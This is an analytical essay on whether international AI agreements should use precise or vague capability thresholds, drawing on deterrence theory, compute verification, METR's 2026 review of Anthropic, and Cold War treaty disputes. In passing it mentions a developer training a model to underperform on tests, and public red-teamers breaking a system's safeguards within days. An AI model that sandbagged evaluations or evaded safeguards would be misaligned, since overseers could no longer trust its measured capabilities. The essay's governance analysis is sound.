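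A referee's rulings could narrow a vague AI threshold in the same way. If the trigger may be anywhere from 80 to 120 and a referee rules that a model at 100 is allowed, the trigger must lie between 100 and 120. A developer that expected no further rulings would now stop at 100, because going on to 118 would give it an average payoff of only 91. But a referee who waited for a disputed model before ruling might find that the developer had already built one at 118.

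### Leaving the response to chance

A vague threshold might also deter developers because nobody can predict what will happen to one that approaches it. Schelling (1980) analysed threats of this kind in *The Strategy of Conflict*. A government that threatens all-out nuclear war over a minor provocation is hard to believe, because the war would destroy it too. It can more believably do something that raises the risk of a war that neither side wants or fully controls. Schelling compares this to two people in a rowing boat. If one says, "Row, or I'll tip the boat over and drown us both", the other won't believe it. Rocking the boat is more persuasive, because it might tip over even if neither of them wants it to.

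Schelling describes the brink of war as a curved slope that gets steeper towards the bottom, on which nobody can be sure how likely the next step is to cause a fall. The way risk increases also affects where an AI developer stops. In the stopping example, each step between 80 and 120 is equally risky. If the chance of having passed the trigger instead rose with the square of the distance from 80, it would be 6 per cent at 90, 25 per cent at 100 and 56 per cent at 110. The developer would then stop at about 107, with a 44 per cent chance of incurring the penalty. A wide range can therefore restrain a developer somewhat if later steps are riskier than earlier ones, though the developer here still goes past 100, where it would have stopped if it had known the limit.

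But Schelling warns that a threat deters poorly when the uncertainty is about the threatener's own motives. If a government says only that it may or may not retaliate, as it chooses, its opponent can guess that it would prefer not to. This is a serious problem for vague AI agreements. Suppose the signatories promise "appropriate measures" against any "dangerous" model. A government that wants to train one may expect the others to avoid a damaging confrontation and use the vague wording as an excuse. Schelling's argument would support a vague threshold better if an independent body interpreted it and sanctions followed automatically, so the signatories couldn't call them off.

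A rival's panic would also be outside everyone's control. A government that fears falling behind might sabotage a data centre before finding out whether its rival had broken the agreement. That possibility could discourage a large training run, but using it as a deterrent means accepting some chance that the sabotage will happen. Schelling adds that getting away with a risky act doesn't show that it was safe, any more than surviving one round of Russian roulette does. A developer that passes 100 unpunished learns that the trigger is higher if the trigger is hidden but fixed, but it learns much less if the response depends on a rival's mood that month.

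### Misreading a rival

The political scientist Sarah Kreps thinks uncertainty about AI progress is the main danger between states. Her chapter appears in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection about the race to build AI that can reason, learn and plan across many fields. She argues that the most dangerous time is the long period before such a system arrives, when governments know that rivals are making progress but can't tell how much. Governments can count a rival's missiles, but advances in AI are hidden in private code and data.

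Kreps relies on the security dilemma, in which one state does something to protect itself and its rival, unable to tell whether the move is defensive, assumes it is hostile and responds in kind. If waiting means facing a stronger opponent, striking early can seem sensible. Kreps points to the crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba between 1945 and 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union knew little about each other's capabilities and intentions.

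This uncertainty concerns what a rival can do rather than what an agreement means, but vague wording could make it worse. Suppose American officials learn that a Chinese laboratory has trained a model scoring 95, and the agreed trigger could be anywhere from 90 to 110. The laboratory may think it has complied, while the officials see a one-in-four chance of a breach. If the trigger were known to be 100, the same score would reassure them. A small amount of vagueness can therefore make rivals more nervous even as it makes the developer careful.

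Kreps concludes, more surprisingly, that faster development could be safer if governments could watch each other's progress, because it would shorten the uncertain period. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, argues in the same collection that speed is the danger, since developers in a hurry cut corners on safety and security. The editors add that competition may also make states less willing to be open. Brundage's argument is stronger, because openness would reduce misunderstandings at any speed. Kreps also assumed that full general AI was 15 to 30 years away, which looks far too long after the progress of 2026. A shorter wait leaves less time for misjudgements to build up, but also less time to arrange the openness that Kreps's argument depends on.

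Kreps has in mind published test results, signs of how much compute a country is using, and other indicators that rivals can follow without seeing a model's code. Rivals could compare those indicators with an exact threshold, but the threshold would do little to reassure a government that couldn't see the indicators or suspected its rival of faking them.

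## What a verifier can establish under each kind of threshold

A government that has seen a rival's test results may still be unable to show that the rival broke an agreement. It needs to know what the rival's system can do and what the agreement forbids, and the other parties need to accept its finding. A precise threshold doesn't make tests of the system any less noisy, and Kinniment and colleagues report that abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. But a precise threshold does settle what the agreement forbids. It also makes a finding easier to accept, because nobody can reject it by reading the text differently.

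How much precise wording helps depends on what the dispute is about. In *Why a Good Verification System Can Give Ambiguous Evidence*, O'Neill (1991) sorted twelve American charges of Soviet treaty violations by the kind of dispute involved. Six were mainly about facts, such as the size of underground nuclear tests. Two were about wording, two were about both, and two were about neither. Better drafting might have settled the two disputes about wording and helped with the two about both.

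### Catching a breach with a noisy test

Suppose an agreement sets a limit of 100 on some test, and readings have a standard error of 5, so about two-thirds of them fall within 5 points of the true value. To avoid too many false accusations, the verifier objects only to readings above 108. A party whose true value is exactly 100 then has about a 5 per cent chance of being wrongly accused. The verifier catches a party whose true value is 110 about 66 per cent of the time.

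Suppose the agreement instead says "dangerously capable", and honest readers could put the limit anywhere from 90 to 130. If the verifier objects to a reading of 109, the accused party can choose an interpretation under which it complied. The verifier needs a reading above 138 to establish a violation under every interpretation.

| True capability | Chance of an objection, limit of 100 | Chance of an objection that survives every reading of the phrase |
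| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 5% | Almost none |
| 110 | 66% | Almost none |
| 120 | 99% | Almost none |
| 130 | Almost certain | 5% |
| 140 | Almost certain | 66% |

The verifier could instead apply the strictest interpretation and object to anything above 98. It would then catch nearly every party at 110, but it would also accuse two-thirds of those at 100, a level that most interpretations of the phrase allow.

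A more accurate test helps the verifier equally under either kind of limit. If the verifier averages four independent readings, the standard error falls to 2.5. It can then object above 104 under the exact limit, or above 134 under the vague one, with the same risk of a false accusation. A party would face a 66 per cent chance of an objection at 105 or 135, instead of at 110 or 140. Even with a perfect test, a party under the vague limit could reach 130 before the verifier had an objection that nobody could dispute. Averaging reduces the error this much only if the errors in the readings are independent. If a developer has trained its model to do badly on the test, all four readings will be too low.

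Missing a small breach may not matter much. New Paradigms Forum's *Challenges of Knowing and Not Knowing* describes the Baker-Nitze test, a traditional American standard for arms control. The test requires verifiers to be able to catch militarily significant cheating in time to respond, but it doesn't require certainty. If the scale in the example were Epoch AI's index, a 10-point breach would represent about nine months of progress at the recent rate, and a 40-point breach nearly three years. A verifier that usually misses 10-point breaches might still pass the test, but one that usually misses anything smaller than 40 points probably wouldn't.

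A detection rate also means little without the rate of false accusations. O'Neill points out that a government could detect every violation by accusing its rival whatever the evidence. In the example, objecting above 105 instead of 108 raises the chance of catching a party at 110 from 66 to 84 per cent, but it triples the chance of wrongly accusing a party at 100, to 16 per cent.

Even when the limit is exactly 100, two honest governments may disagree about whether a reading above 108 shows that a rival cheated. Suppose they know that the rival either stopped at 100 or went on to 110. A government that initially put the chance of cheating at 5 per cent should raise it to 39 per cent after the reading, while one that started at 50 per cent should raise it to 92 per cent. The reading may therefore convince the second government but not the first. O'Neill argues that neither is being stubborn,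 because earlier experience of a rival is also evidence.

### Why better verification can leave more doubt

American officials in the 1980s wanted verification to leave as little ambiguity as possible. O'Neill shows that a better system can sometimes leave an inspector *less* sure that a suspected rival has cheated, because a rival that knows about the system is less likely to cheat.

In O'Neill's model, one state decides whether to cheat. The other sees an imperfect signal of whether the first cheated and decides whether to accuse it. A state that cheats gains *A* if it isn't accused and loses 1 if it is. Only that state knows *A*, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. If the other state accuses a cheater with probability *h*, cheating is worth *A*(1 − *h*) − *h* on average, so the first state cheats only if *A* is greater than *h*/(1 − *h*). With O'Neill's poorer signal, *h*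 is about 0.32 and the state cheats if *A* exceeds 0.47. With the better signal, *h* is about 0.47 and *A* must exceed 0.88.

| | Poorer signal | Better signal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Signal is "guilty" when the state has cheated | 30% | 76% |
| Signal is "guilty" when the state has complied | 20% | 10% |
| How often the state cheats | 53% | 12% |
| Chance of cheating after a "guilty" signal | 63% | 50% |
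| Chance of cheating after an "innocent" signal | 50% | 3% |

The result is easier to understand by counting cases. With the better signal, the state cheats in 116 cases out of 1,000, and 88 of these produce a "guilty" signal. The 884 honest cases also produce 88 "guilty" signals, which are false alarms. An inspector who sees "guilty" is therefore equally likely to be looking at a cheating case or an honest one, though the state cheats far less often than before.

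People who judge an AI agreement by how conclusive its investigations are could therefore abandon a system that works well. O'Neill worries that opponents of arms control could use the demand for unambiguous evidence to block worthwhile treaties. But his result doesn't always hold, and it depends on the rival knowing how good the verification is. In another of his examples, a better signal makes the inspector more cautious, so false accusations fall from 24 to 10 per cent while cheating rises from 12.5 to 14.3 per cent. Both sides still prefer the better signal.

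None of this supports vague thresholds, because O'Neill is discussing doubt about the facts and sets aside "semantic fuzziness in the treaty language". In his model, doubt after a "guilty" signal can be a by-product of deterrence, but doubt about wording weakens deterrence. Suppose vague wording lets half of the accused cheats avoid any penalty. Then *h* falls from 0.47 to about 0.23, and if the inspector doesn't change its behaviour, the state cheats 69 per cent of the time instead of 12 per cent.

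### Access that exposes secrets

An inspector needs access to learn anything, and the other side may refuse it even if it has nothing to hide. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) models a deal in which one state promises not to arm and another monitors it. Monitoring has to be good enough to deter cheating, but it mustn't reveal so much that the monitoring state would gain more by exploiting what it learns than by keeping the deal.

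Suppose a developer would gain 10 from a secret training run if it went undetected and lose 30 if inspectors caught it. The developer can expect no net gain from cheating if the chance of detection is at least 25 per cent. The inspectors work for a rival to whom the deal is worth 8. Access that catches a share *x* of violations also lets the rival copy methods worth 20*x*, so the rival will keep the deal only while *x* is below 40 per cent. Any level of access that catches between 25 and 40 per cent of violations would therefore deter cheating without giving the rival a reason to break the deal. If the methods were worth 40*x*, the rival would break the deal to exploit them once *x* passed 20 per cent, and no level of access would meet both conditions.

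Coe and Vaynman prove that if monitoring revealed nothing of value except whether a state was complying, a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat, because the monitored state could allow more access. They think the conflict between access and secrecy is the main obstacle to arms control. Iraq, for example, obstructed inspectors even after suspending its weapons programmes, because it feared the United States would use the inspections to help overthrow its government.

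The conflict is worse when a forbidden activity resembles a permitted one, or when the evidence is kept alongside other secrets. Both are true of AI training. Large data centres are hard to hide, but it's difficult to tell from outside whether their chips are training a new model or running an existing one for customers. The code and logs that would show which also contain the company's best methods.

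A precise threshold can force a developer to reveal how advanced it is. To show that its model is below 100, the developer must let someone measure it, and a rival that learns the score was 97 knows how close the two are. A count of training compute can also reveal how efficient the developer's methods are, because a rival can test the model's abilities once it is on sale and compare them with the number of operations used to train it. Under a vague clause, the developer can describe its safety tests and controls without revealing how advanced it is. A developer that is behind may want to hide this as much as one that is ahead. Coe and Vaynman found that Britain resisted inspections between the world wars for fear of exposing its military weaknesses.

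Inspectors can reduce the problem by reporting only whether a model is above or below the limit. This reveals much less than a score would, although the parties can learn more by repeatedly moving the limit and asking again.

A vague threshold may require inspectors to see more. An inspector deciding whether a model is "dangerously capable" might reasonably ask for the developer's internal tests, its unreleased models and interviews with its researchers, whereas checking a compute limit mainly requires records of what the chips did. An exact limit may therefore protect secrets better than a vague one if inspectors can observe what it limits from a distance, but worse if it applies to a closely guarded ability.

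### What inspectors could check about AI

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) examines how governments could check where AI chips are, whether anyone is using known chips for a large training run, and whether the results of a model evaluation are authentic. Scher and Thiergart suggest an ideal agreement might restrict dangerous AI through international approval of safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe. But they think the field understands AI safety too poorly for that to be a workable goal yet, so they use limits on training compute as a proxy.

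Inspectors could start locating chips straight away by visiting data centres, counting the chips there and setting up cameras. Ruling out a large training run takes more work. Each data centre would keep a record of what its chips did, and inspectors would check the record, partly by rerunning some of the work on computers that both sides trust. They would then work out whether the chip time they couldn't account for was enough for a forbidden run.

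A data centre with 1,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips could perform 2.6 × 10²⁴ operations in a 30-day month at full speed. If inspectors can account for 95 per cent of the chip time, the rest allows only 1.3 × 10²³ operations, too few for a run of 10²⁴. But after eight months, the unexplained time is enough for slightly more than 10²⁴ operations, and the inspectors can no longer rule out such a run. Developers can also split a run between several sites, so Scher and Thiergart think inspectors may have to monitor even fairly small data centres.

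Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six largely independent ways to check compliance:

- security features built into the chips
- devices that read the data passing between chips
- sensors that record things such as power use
- whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence.

According to the analysis, a full version of any one of these methods could verify compliance on its own. Governments could use whistleblowers and interviews with little preparation, though nobody knows how well these would work against a determined state. The three technical methods need a lot of development, and until then states could probably get around them. The analysis covers only work that uses thousands of chips for several months.

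The two reports suggest a rough division between commitments that inspectors can check and those that need someone to judge what a model can do.

| Commitment | What inspectors must establish | Who must judge capability or risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Keep AI chips at declared sites | Number and location of chips | Nobody |
| Train no model above 10²⁴ operations | How much chip time remains unexplained | Drafters, when they choose the number |
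| Release no model that scores above 60 on a named test | That the developer tested the right model and reported the true score | Drafters, when they choose the test and the score |
| Release no model that poses "unmanageable" risk | What the model can do and how well safeguards work | Inspectors, in every case |
| Follow an approved safety case | Whether the developer did what the case requires | Whoever approves the case |

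With a precise threshold, drafters rather than inspectors must judge what is dangerous. Baker and colleagues say that even if inspectors can prove that a model took fewer than X operations or scored below Y on a risk test, a separate analysis must show whether such rules address the real concern.

A limit on a test score is harder to verify than it looks. Secure hardware could show that the tested model was the one in use, without giving the evaluators a copy, but not that the test measured the danger. Scher and Thiergart warn that inspectors may remain unable to verify many important properties of AI systems even if engineers solve the security problems, because the science of evaluation is still young.

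New hardware may also ease the conflict between access and secrecy. Scher and Thiergart describe a tamper-proof processor that would sit beside an AI chip and confirm that it was doing the declared work, without revealing that work. They think engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and fit it to existing chips. This would suit exact rules much better than vague ones, because a processor can check whether a count exceeds a limit but not whether a risk is "unmanageable".

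### Clear conditions and accurate ones

The parties to an agreement must also be able to tell when it is safe to relax a limit. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) considers what conditions the parties should meet before they raise a limit on training compute. A good condition would be accurate, so that meeting it meant the danger had fallen, and verifiable, so that everyone could tell whether the parties had met it. Finke argues that verifiability "generally trades off against accuracy" because it is hard to say unambiguously how far safety research has come or how well society could cope with more capable AI.

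| Condition for raising the limit | Accuracy | Verifiability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A fixed date | Low | High |
| No serious AI incidents | Medium | High |
| A joint global AI project exists | Medium | High |
| Enough progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium |
| A state withdraws, citing extraordinary events | Low | Low |

These grades are Finke's own judgements, but the reasons for them are mostly convincing. A date arrives whether or not anyone has made AI safer. A lack of incidents under strict limits is weak evidence of what would happen without them, and someone who wanted to keep the limits could cause an incident on purpose. The last row also shows that a vague condition isn't necessarily accurate. A departing state can interpret "extraordinary events" however it wants, so the other states learn little about the danger from that condition.

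A condition can also seem accurate until somebody tests it harder. The parties might agree to raise the limit once skilled testers fail to make a capable model produce harmful output. In research that Finke cites, testers spent a total of 3,000 hours attacking one system, and none succeeded on all ten test cases. When its developers invited the public to try, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. Parties that relied on the first result would have raised the limit too soon.

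How much accuracy is worth giving up for a clear verdict depends on whether the parties would accept a less clear one. Suppose a fixed date is the right time to raise the limit in 60 per cent of cases, and nobody disputes that it has arrived. An expert council is right in 85 per cent of cases, but the parties accept only 70 per cent of its rulings. Either way, about 60 per cent of cases end in a correct decision that all the parties accept.

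Finke ranks accuracy above verifiability and would put off choosing the conditions for raising the compute limit. The limit would apply at once, and a new organisation would have five years to propose the conditions. If the parties couldn't agree on them, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. Because the limit would lapse by default, a state that dislikes it would gain by stalling.

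Finke also considers limiting capabilities directly, which would need no proxy. One drawback is that nobody has an "adversarially robust specification" of capability levels, meaning a definition that would hold up against developers trying to get around it.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

In 2026 METR had an unusually good chance to check a company against a numerical threshold. Anthropic uses a "dramatic acceleration" threshold for the risk that AI will speed up AI research, and Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives its value as a doubling. In August Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Anthropic was less sure in the private version of its report, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Its central estimate was just below 2. It thought this estimate was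 more likely to be too high than too low, but still found it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators.

METR's staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from August to October. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing and staffing (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times the old rate wouldn't have surprised them.

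METR's main statistical estimate was 1.9, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or that its models may be less tuned to the tests than other companies' models.

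A treaty that used the same threshold of 2 would also have to specify the test, the period for comparison, which models to include, and whether to count only the acceleration that AI causes. METR's rough guess is that AI accounts for 80 per cent of the acceleration. If the total is 1.9, AI is then responsible for 0.72 of the extra 0.9, and the figure for AI alone is about 1.7. If the treaty left these details out, an evaluator could place Anthropic above or below the threshold without making a mistake.

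People who studied the evidence closely came to different conclusions. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. In a post quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR's Ajeya Cotra went further and wrote that the "dramatic acceleration" threshold seemed to have been crossed already.

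Outsiders can't easily decide who is right. METR reports in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. Publishing everything might not have settled the question either, because much of the redacted evidence had "multiple plausible interpretations" and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to put it together.

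Anthropic could show METR its secrets because METR wasn't a competitor. An independent evaluator can ease the conflict that Coe and Vaynman describe, but everyone else has to trust the evaluator. Brinsa reports that METR acknowledged readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check. Mowshowitz thinks METR was hinting at a stronger case than it could publish, and suggests that Congress should demand the full report.

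The terms of access affect how justified this trust is. In November METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and say whether its findings depended on them. A few weeks earlier, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had written *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* using only the company's own report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication. Anthropic didn't ask for any redactions, but readers have good reason to discount praise from reviewers whose criticism the company could have blocked.

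A company's conclusion can also be correct when its evidence is inadequate. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report, which concluded that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Anthropic's models automating research. METR agreed, but largely because of evidence that appeared later, including METR's own tests. It considered the evidence in the report inadequate. For example, Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and had counted a missing answer as a "no".

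Governments would trust a shared evaluator less readily than METR's readers trust METR. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* proposes a technical secretariat that rival states would run together. The secretariat would receive a narrow set of records on chip use and ask for closer access when something looked wrong. The parties would agree in advance on what counted as a significant breach and what would follow. This would leave less room for argument after a finding, but a government could still reject the finding by saying it didn't trust the secretariat. *The politics of verification*, a chapter from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, observes that technical problems stay solved, but relations between states can turn from détente to confrontation almost overnight. If that happened, a government that had accepted redacted evidence one year might demand to see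 all of it the next.

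## What arms control treaties with vague and precise limits show

The United States and the Soviet Union spent decades accusing each other of crossing treaty limits, and enough of the record is now public to see how well vague and precise limits worked. Four treaties signed between 1972 and 1996 give a good idea of how two hostile governments argue over a vague term. Statistical studies of treaties can't show this, though they can show where negotiators use vague terms.

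### "Heavy" missiles in SALT I

The SALT I Interim Agreement of May 1972 froze the number of launchers for intercontinental missiles. Article II also barred each side from converting launchers for "light" missiles into launchers for "heavy" ones. The text, reproduced in NTI's *SALT I Interim Agreement*, doesn't define either word.

The Americans wanted this article because of the SS-9, the largest Soviet missile in 1972, which particularly worried Washington, according to the Aerospace Corporation (2021). The Soviet delegation refused to agree on a definition of a heavy missile and maintained that the agreement didn't need one. So on the last day of the talks, the Americans unilaterally declared that they would treat any missile as heavy if its volume was "significantly greater" than that of the largest light missile then in service on either side. They added that they expected the Soviet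 Union to take this into account.

The same delegations could agree on a number when both were willing. That day they agreed that a ban on "significantly" enlarging missile silos meant no increase of more than 10 to 15 per cent in their present dimensions. This still left unclear how much a silo's volume could grow, because a silo that became 15 per cent deeper would have 15 per cent more room inside, but one that also became 15 per cent wider would have 52 per cent more.

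The Soviet Union then deployed the SS-19, which was bigger than the American statement allowed. The United States complained in early 1975 to the Standing Consultative Commission, where the two governments discussed compliance in private. But the State Department conceded that the missile's size was "not a violation", in a report printed in the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations' *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979). Sidney Graybeal, who had been the American commissioner at the time, told the senators that one side's statements don't bind the other. He also acknowledged that some official explanations to Congress had suggested the American statement would help to control the problem, and some senators had evidently thought the agreement was stricter than it was.

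The two governments moved the question into the talks on a second treaty, SALT II. An American draft from November 1975, held by the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library, still lists the definition as unresolved. The American Presidency Project's *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* reproduces the text signed in 1979, which settled it. A missile was heavy if its launch weight or throw-weight (roughly, the weight it could deliver) exceeded that of the SS-19, the heaviest light missile either side had deployed when they signed. The SS-19 had caused the dispute, and under the new definition it counted as light but anything larger did not.

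Negotiators took seven years to agree on this definition, and the United States never ratified SALT II. But the definition is better drafted than many AI texts. It ties the comparison to the date of signature, which avoids the ambiguity of "today" in a phrase such as "today's most advanced models".

SALT I also led to a precise requirement that satellites could check. When the Soviet Union sent new missile submarines to sea, it had to dismantle older launchers within four months. In early 1976 it fell behind on 41 of them. It admitted this before the Americans raised the matter, promised to finish by June and agreed to start no more sea trials of such submarines until then. The State Department reported that the Soviet Union kept both promises. Graybeal called the delay the only clear violation he knew of, but it caused much less trouble than the SS-19, which didn't violate the agreement.

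### "Tested in an ABM mode"

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, signed on the same day as SALT I, limited defences against long-range missiles. Its negotiators worried that a country might get around the limits by improving other systems, such as anti-aircraft missiles. Article VI therefore barred the parties from giving such systems "capabilities to counter strategic ballistic missiles" and from testing them "in an ABM mode". This limit is the closest of those discussed here to an AI capability threshold, because it concerned what systems could do rather than their size or number.

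Graybeal thought the negotiators were right to leave numbers out. He argued that a quantitative definition of an ABM test could invite the other side "to design around the limitations", and that general language often made it easier to challenge suspicious behaviour. The Americans still announced their own interpretation in April 1972. They would consider a radar tested in an ABM mode if, for example, it took measurements of a cooperating target during re-entry, but not if it was used only for range safety or to collect test data.

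In 1973 and 1974, American intelligence saw signs that a radar from the SA-5, a Soviet anti-aircraft system, was tracking strategic missiles in flight. The radar might have been collecting data on the missiles, which was allowed, or the Soviet Union might have been taking a first step towards turning the SA-5 into a missile defence. The Americans considered the evidence ambiguous but complained anyway. The Soviet Union denied testing any air defence radar in an ABM mode and pointed out that the treaty didn't limit radars used for range safety. The activity stopped soon afterwards.

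This is decent evidence for Graybeal's view. The Americans didn't have to prove a breach, and the Soviet Union could stop without admitting one. It isn't conclusive, because the Soviet Union may have stopped only because it had finished what it was doing.

The Soviet Union also used vague wording against the United States. SALT I banned "deliberate concealment measures" that hindered verification. From 1973, the United States put prefabricated shelters of about 2,700 square feet over some of its missile silos during building work. It said the shelters kept out bad weather, but the Soviet Union said the shelters hid the silos from its satellites. The United States insisted it was complying, but it cut the shelters' size by almost half and stopped using them in 1979.

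Both complaints went through the Standing Consultative Commission. Graybeal credited the commission's privacy, which let the two sides discuss an ambiguous situation before outsiders decided that one of them had cheated. Both governments also wanted the agreements to survive. A government that wanted to leave could have used the same vague words to justify it.

The two sides gradually made the phrase more exact. Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces' *A History of the ABM Treaty in Russia* (2000) says most of the early American complaints fell in "gray" areas, which the governments tried to clear up with agreed statements, including one on testing in an ABM mode. But one party could still try to loosen the treaty on its own, as the Reagan administration did in the 1980s when it adopted a "broad interpretation" that would have allowed more testing of space-based defences. The encyclopedia entry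 *SALT Treaties* calls this interpretation "ill-conceived" and says it was later repudiated.

Defences against shorter-range missiles posed a harder problem in the 1990s, because the treaty didn't ban them but they might also work against strategic missiles. In March 1997, Presidents Clinton and Yeltsin reaffirmed that such defences must not pose "a realistic threat" to the other side's strategic forces, according to FAS's *Joint Statement*. In September, their governments added numerical limits, which the Congressional Research Service's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty Demarcation and Succession Agreements* summarises.

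| Speed of the interceptor | Limits on testing and basing | Who decided whether it complied |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Below 3 km a second | No tests against targets faster than 5 km a second or with ranges above 3,500 km | Settled by the agreement |
| Faster | The same test limits, and no interceptors in space | Each country for itself |

A warhead from an intercontinental missile arrives at about 7 kilometres a second, so a defence that has only faced slower targets is less likely to stop one. The negotiators had switched from judging a defence by what it could do to judging it by how its owner had tested it. They also anticipated that a party might call an interceptor something else, so under the common understandings published by FAS (1997), any missile that a party had tested even once against a ballistic target counted as an interceptor in all its launches.

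The numerical limits resolved only the easy cases, so each country had to judge the hard ones for itself. For the faster interceptors, the Weekly Compilation of Presidential Documents (1997) records only a declaration of plans, including that neither side intended to build a land-based interceptor faster than 5.5 kilometres a second. The 1997 agreements never took effect, and the United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002.

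### A limit of 150 kilotons

Precise limits can cause just as much trouble as vague ones. The 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. Designers can't predict a bomb's yield exactly, so an accompanying understanding allowed one or two slight, accidental breaches a year.

Van der Vink and Paine (1993), in an article also titled *The Politics of Verification*, describe how the negotiators arrived at 150 kilotons. The head of the American arms control agency recommended 75. Nixon proposed 100 in Moscow. Before the Soviet side could answer, Secretary of State Henry Kissinger raised the offer to 150 because the defence secretary wouldn't accept less. Seismic stations abroad could have monitored any of these limits, so van der Vink and Paine think the Americans probably chose 150 because it would interfere least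 with their weapons programme. The limit didn't apply until 1976. The United States used the time before then to test prototypes two to seven times more powerful than the limit, and assumed the Soviet Union was doing the same. AI developers would have a similar reason to hurry if an agreement set a training limit that took effect two years later.

The governments planned to check compliance by measuring the shaking of the ground from far away. Seismologists first calculate the explosion's magnitude, *M*, and then convert it into a yield, *q*, in kilotons, using

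*M* = *A* + *B* log *q* + a correction for the test site.

The Americans estimated *A* and *B* mostly from explosions of known yield in Nevada, where hot rock deep underground weakens seismic waves. The rock under the Soviet site in Kazakhstan is cooler, so an explosion of the same size there produces a stronger signal. The Americans had known of this problem since 1965, when they set off an 80-kiloton bomb in Alaska and the Nevada formula gave an estimate of 300 kilotons.

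The actual values of *A* and *B* are classified, but a made-up example shows how much the correction matters. If *B* is 0.75 and the true correction is 0.35, a legal test of 150 kilotons appears to be about 440 kilotons when analysts leave the correction out, and about 257 kilotons when they use half of it.

When the Americans began estimating yields under the treaty in 1976, many Soviet tests appeared to be well over the limit. The Carter administration protested privately, and the Soviet government rejected the charge. In 1977, an American scientific panel accepted that the estimates were too high, but it recommended only about half the correction that the data suggested, because it didn't want to underestimate Soviet tests. The Americans used this smaller correction, and from 1981 to 1990 their government repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations.

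With the best estimate of the correction, a few Soviet tests still appeared to exceed 150 kilotons, but random error could explain those readings. American methods had a "factor-of-2" uncertainty, meaning that 95 per cent of measurements of a 150-kiloton test would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. If a country carried out 20 tests at exactly 150 kilotons, about ten would be expected to measure above the limit. The government had in effect omitted the safety margin that the detection model uses to avoid false accusations.

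Officials also misdescribed the uncertainty. They told Congress that a Soviet test measured at 150 kilotons might well have been 300. But a 300-kiloton test had less than a one in 40 chance of measuring 150 or lower, and the same chance of measuring over 600, so a government that wanted to cheat couldn't count on the error being in its favour.

Seismologists could have reduced the uncertainty by combining independent methods. Using two lowers the factor from 2 to about 1.6, and using three lowers it to 1.5. Announcing the yields of a few explosions at each site would also have removed most of the error in the correction. The treaty provided for this exchange of data, but only after ratification, which the Senate put off partly because some senators thought the measurements weren't good enough.

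Van der Vink and Paine blame politics, arguing that the Reagan and Bush administrations opposed a complete test ban and used the argument over measurement to delay one. Their account isn't neutral, since Paine worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, which supported stronger limits on testing. But they also quote a former Pentagon official, who wrote in 1988 that people in government hoping to slow a complete ban regarded the limitations of the administration's preferred method "as virtues". There was also a serious technical case against remote seismic methods. *Test ban compliance*, an article in the journal *Science*, judged them too inaccurate to verify the limit.

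The administration preferred CORRTEX, which uses a cable in a hole about ten metres from the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable, and how fast the cable shortens indicates the yield. Officials expected this to be accurate to within a factor of 1.3. In 1988, the two governments tried it together on an American test in Nevada. CORRTEX gave a yield of 155 to 163 kilotons, which was over the limit. Soviet seismologists gave 140, using the remote method that the Americans had dismissed. The State Department announced that the explosion had complied with the limit.

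A new protocol settled the dispute in 1990. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, it provided for seismic monitoring of tests planned above 50 kilotons, along with CORRTEX-type measurements, and the treaty came into force on 11 December. The Soviet Union had held its last test seven weeks earlier, so the new procedures never applied to a Soviet explosion.

### A ban on every "nuclear explosion"

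The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 has no threshold in its text. Its first article, reproduced in the NPT Briefing Book's *Nuclear Weapon Testing Treaties* (2026), forbids "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion" but doesn't define a nuclear explosion.

The usual reading is that the permitted yield is zero. The Arms Control Association, which supports the treaty, bases this reading on the negotiating record and on a "zero yield" proposal that President Clinton made in August 1995. The negotiators put no yield in the text, which avoided giving weapons designers a figure to test up to.

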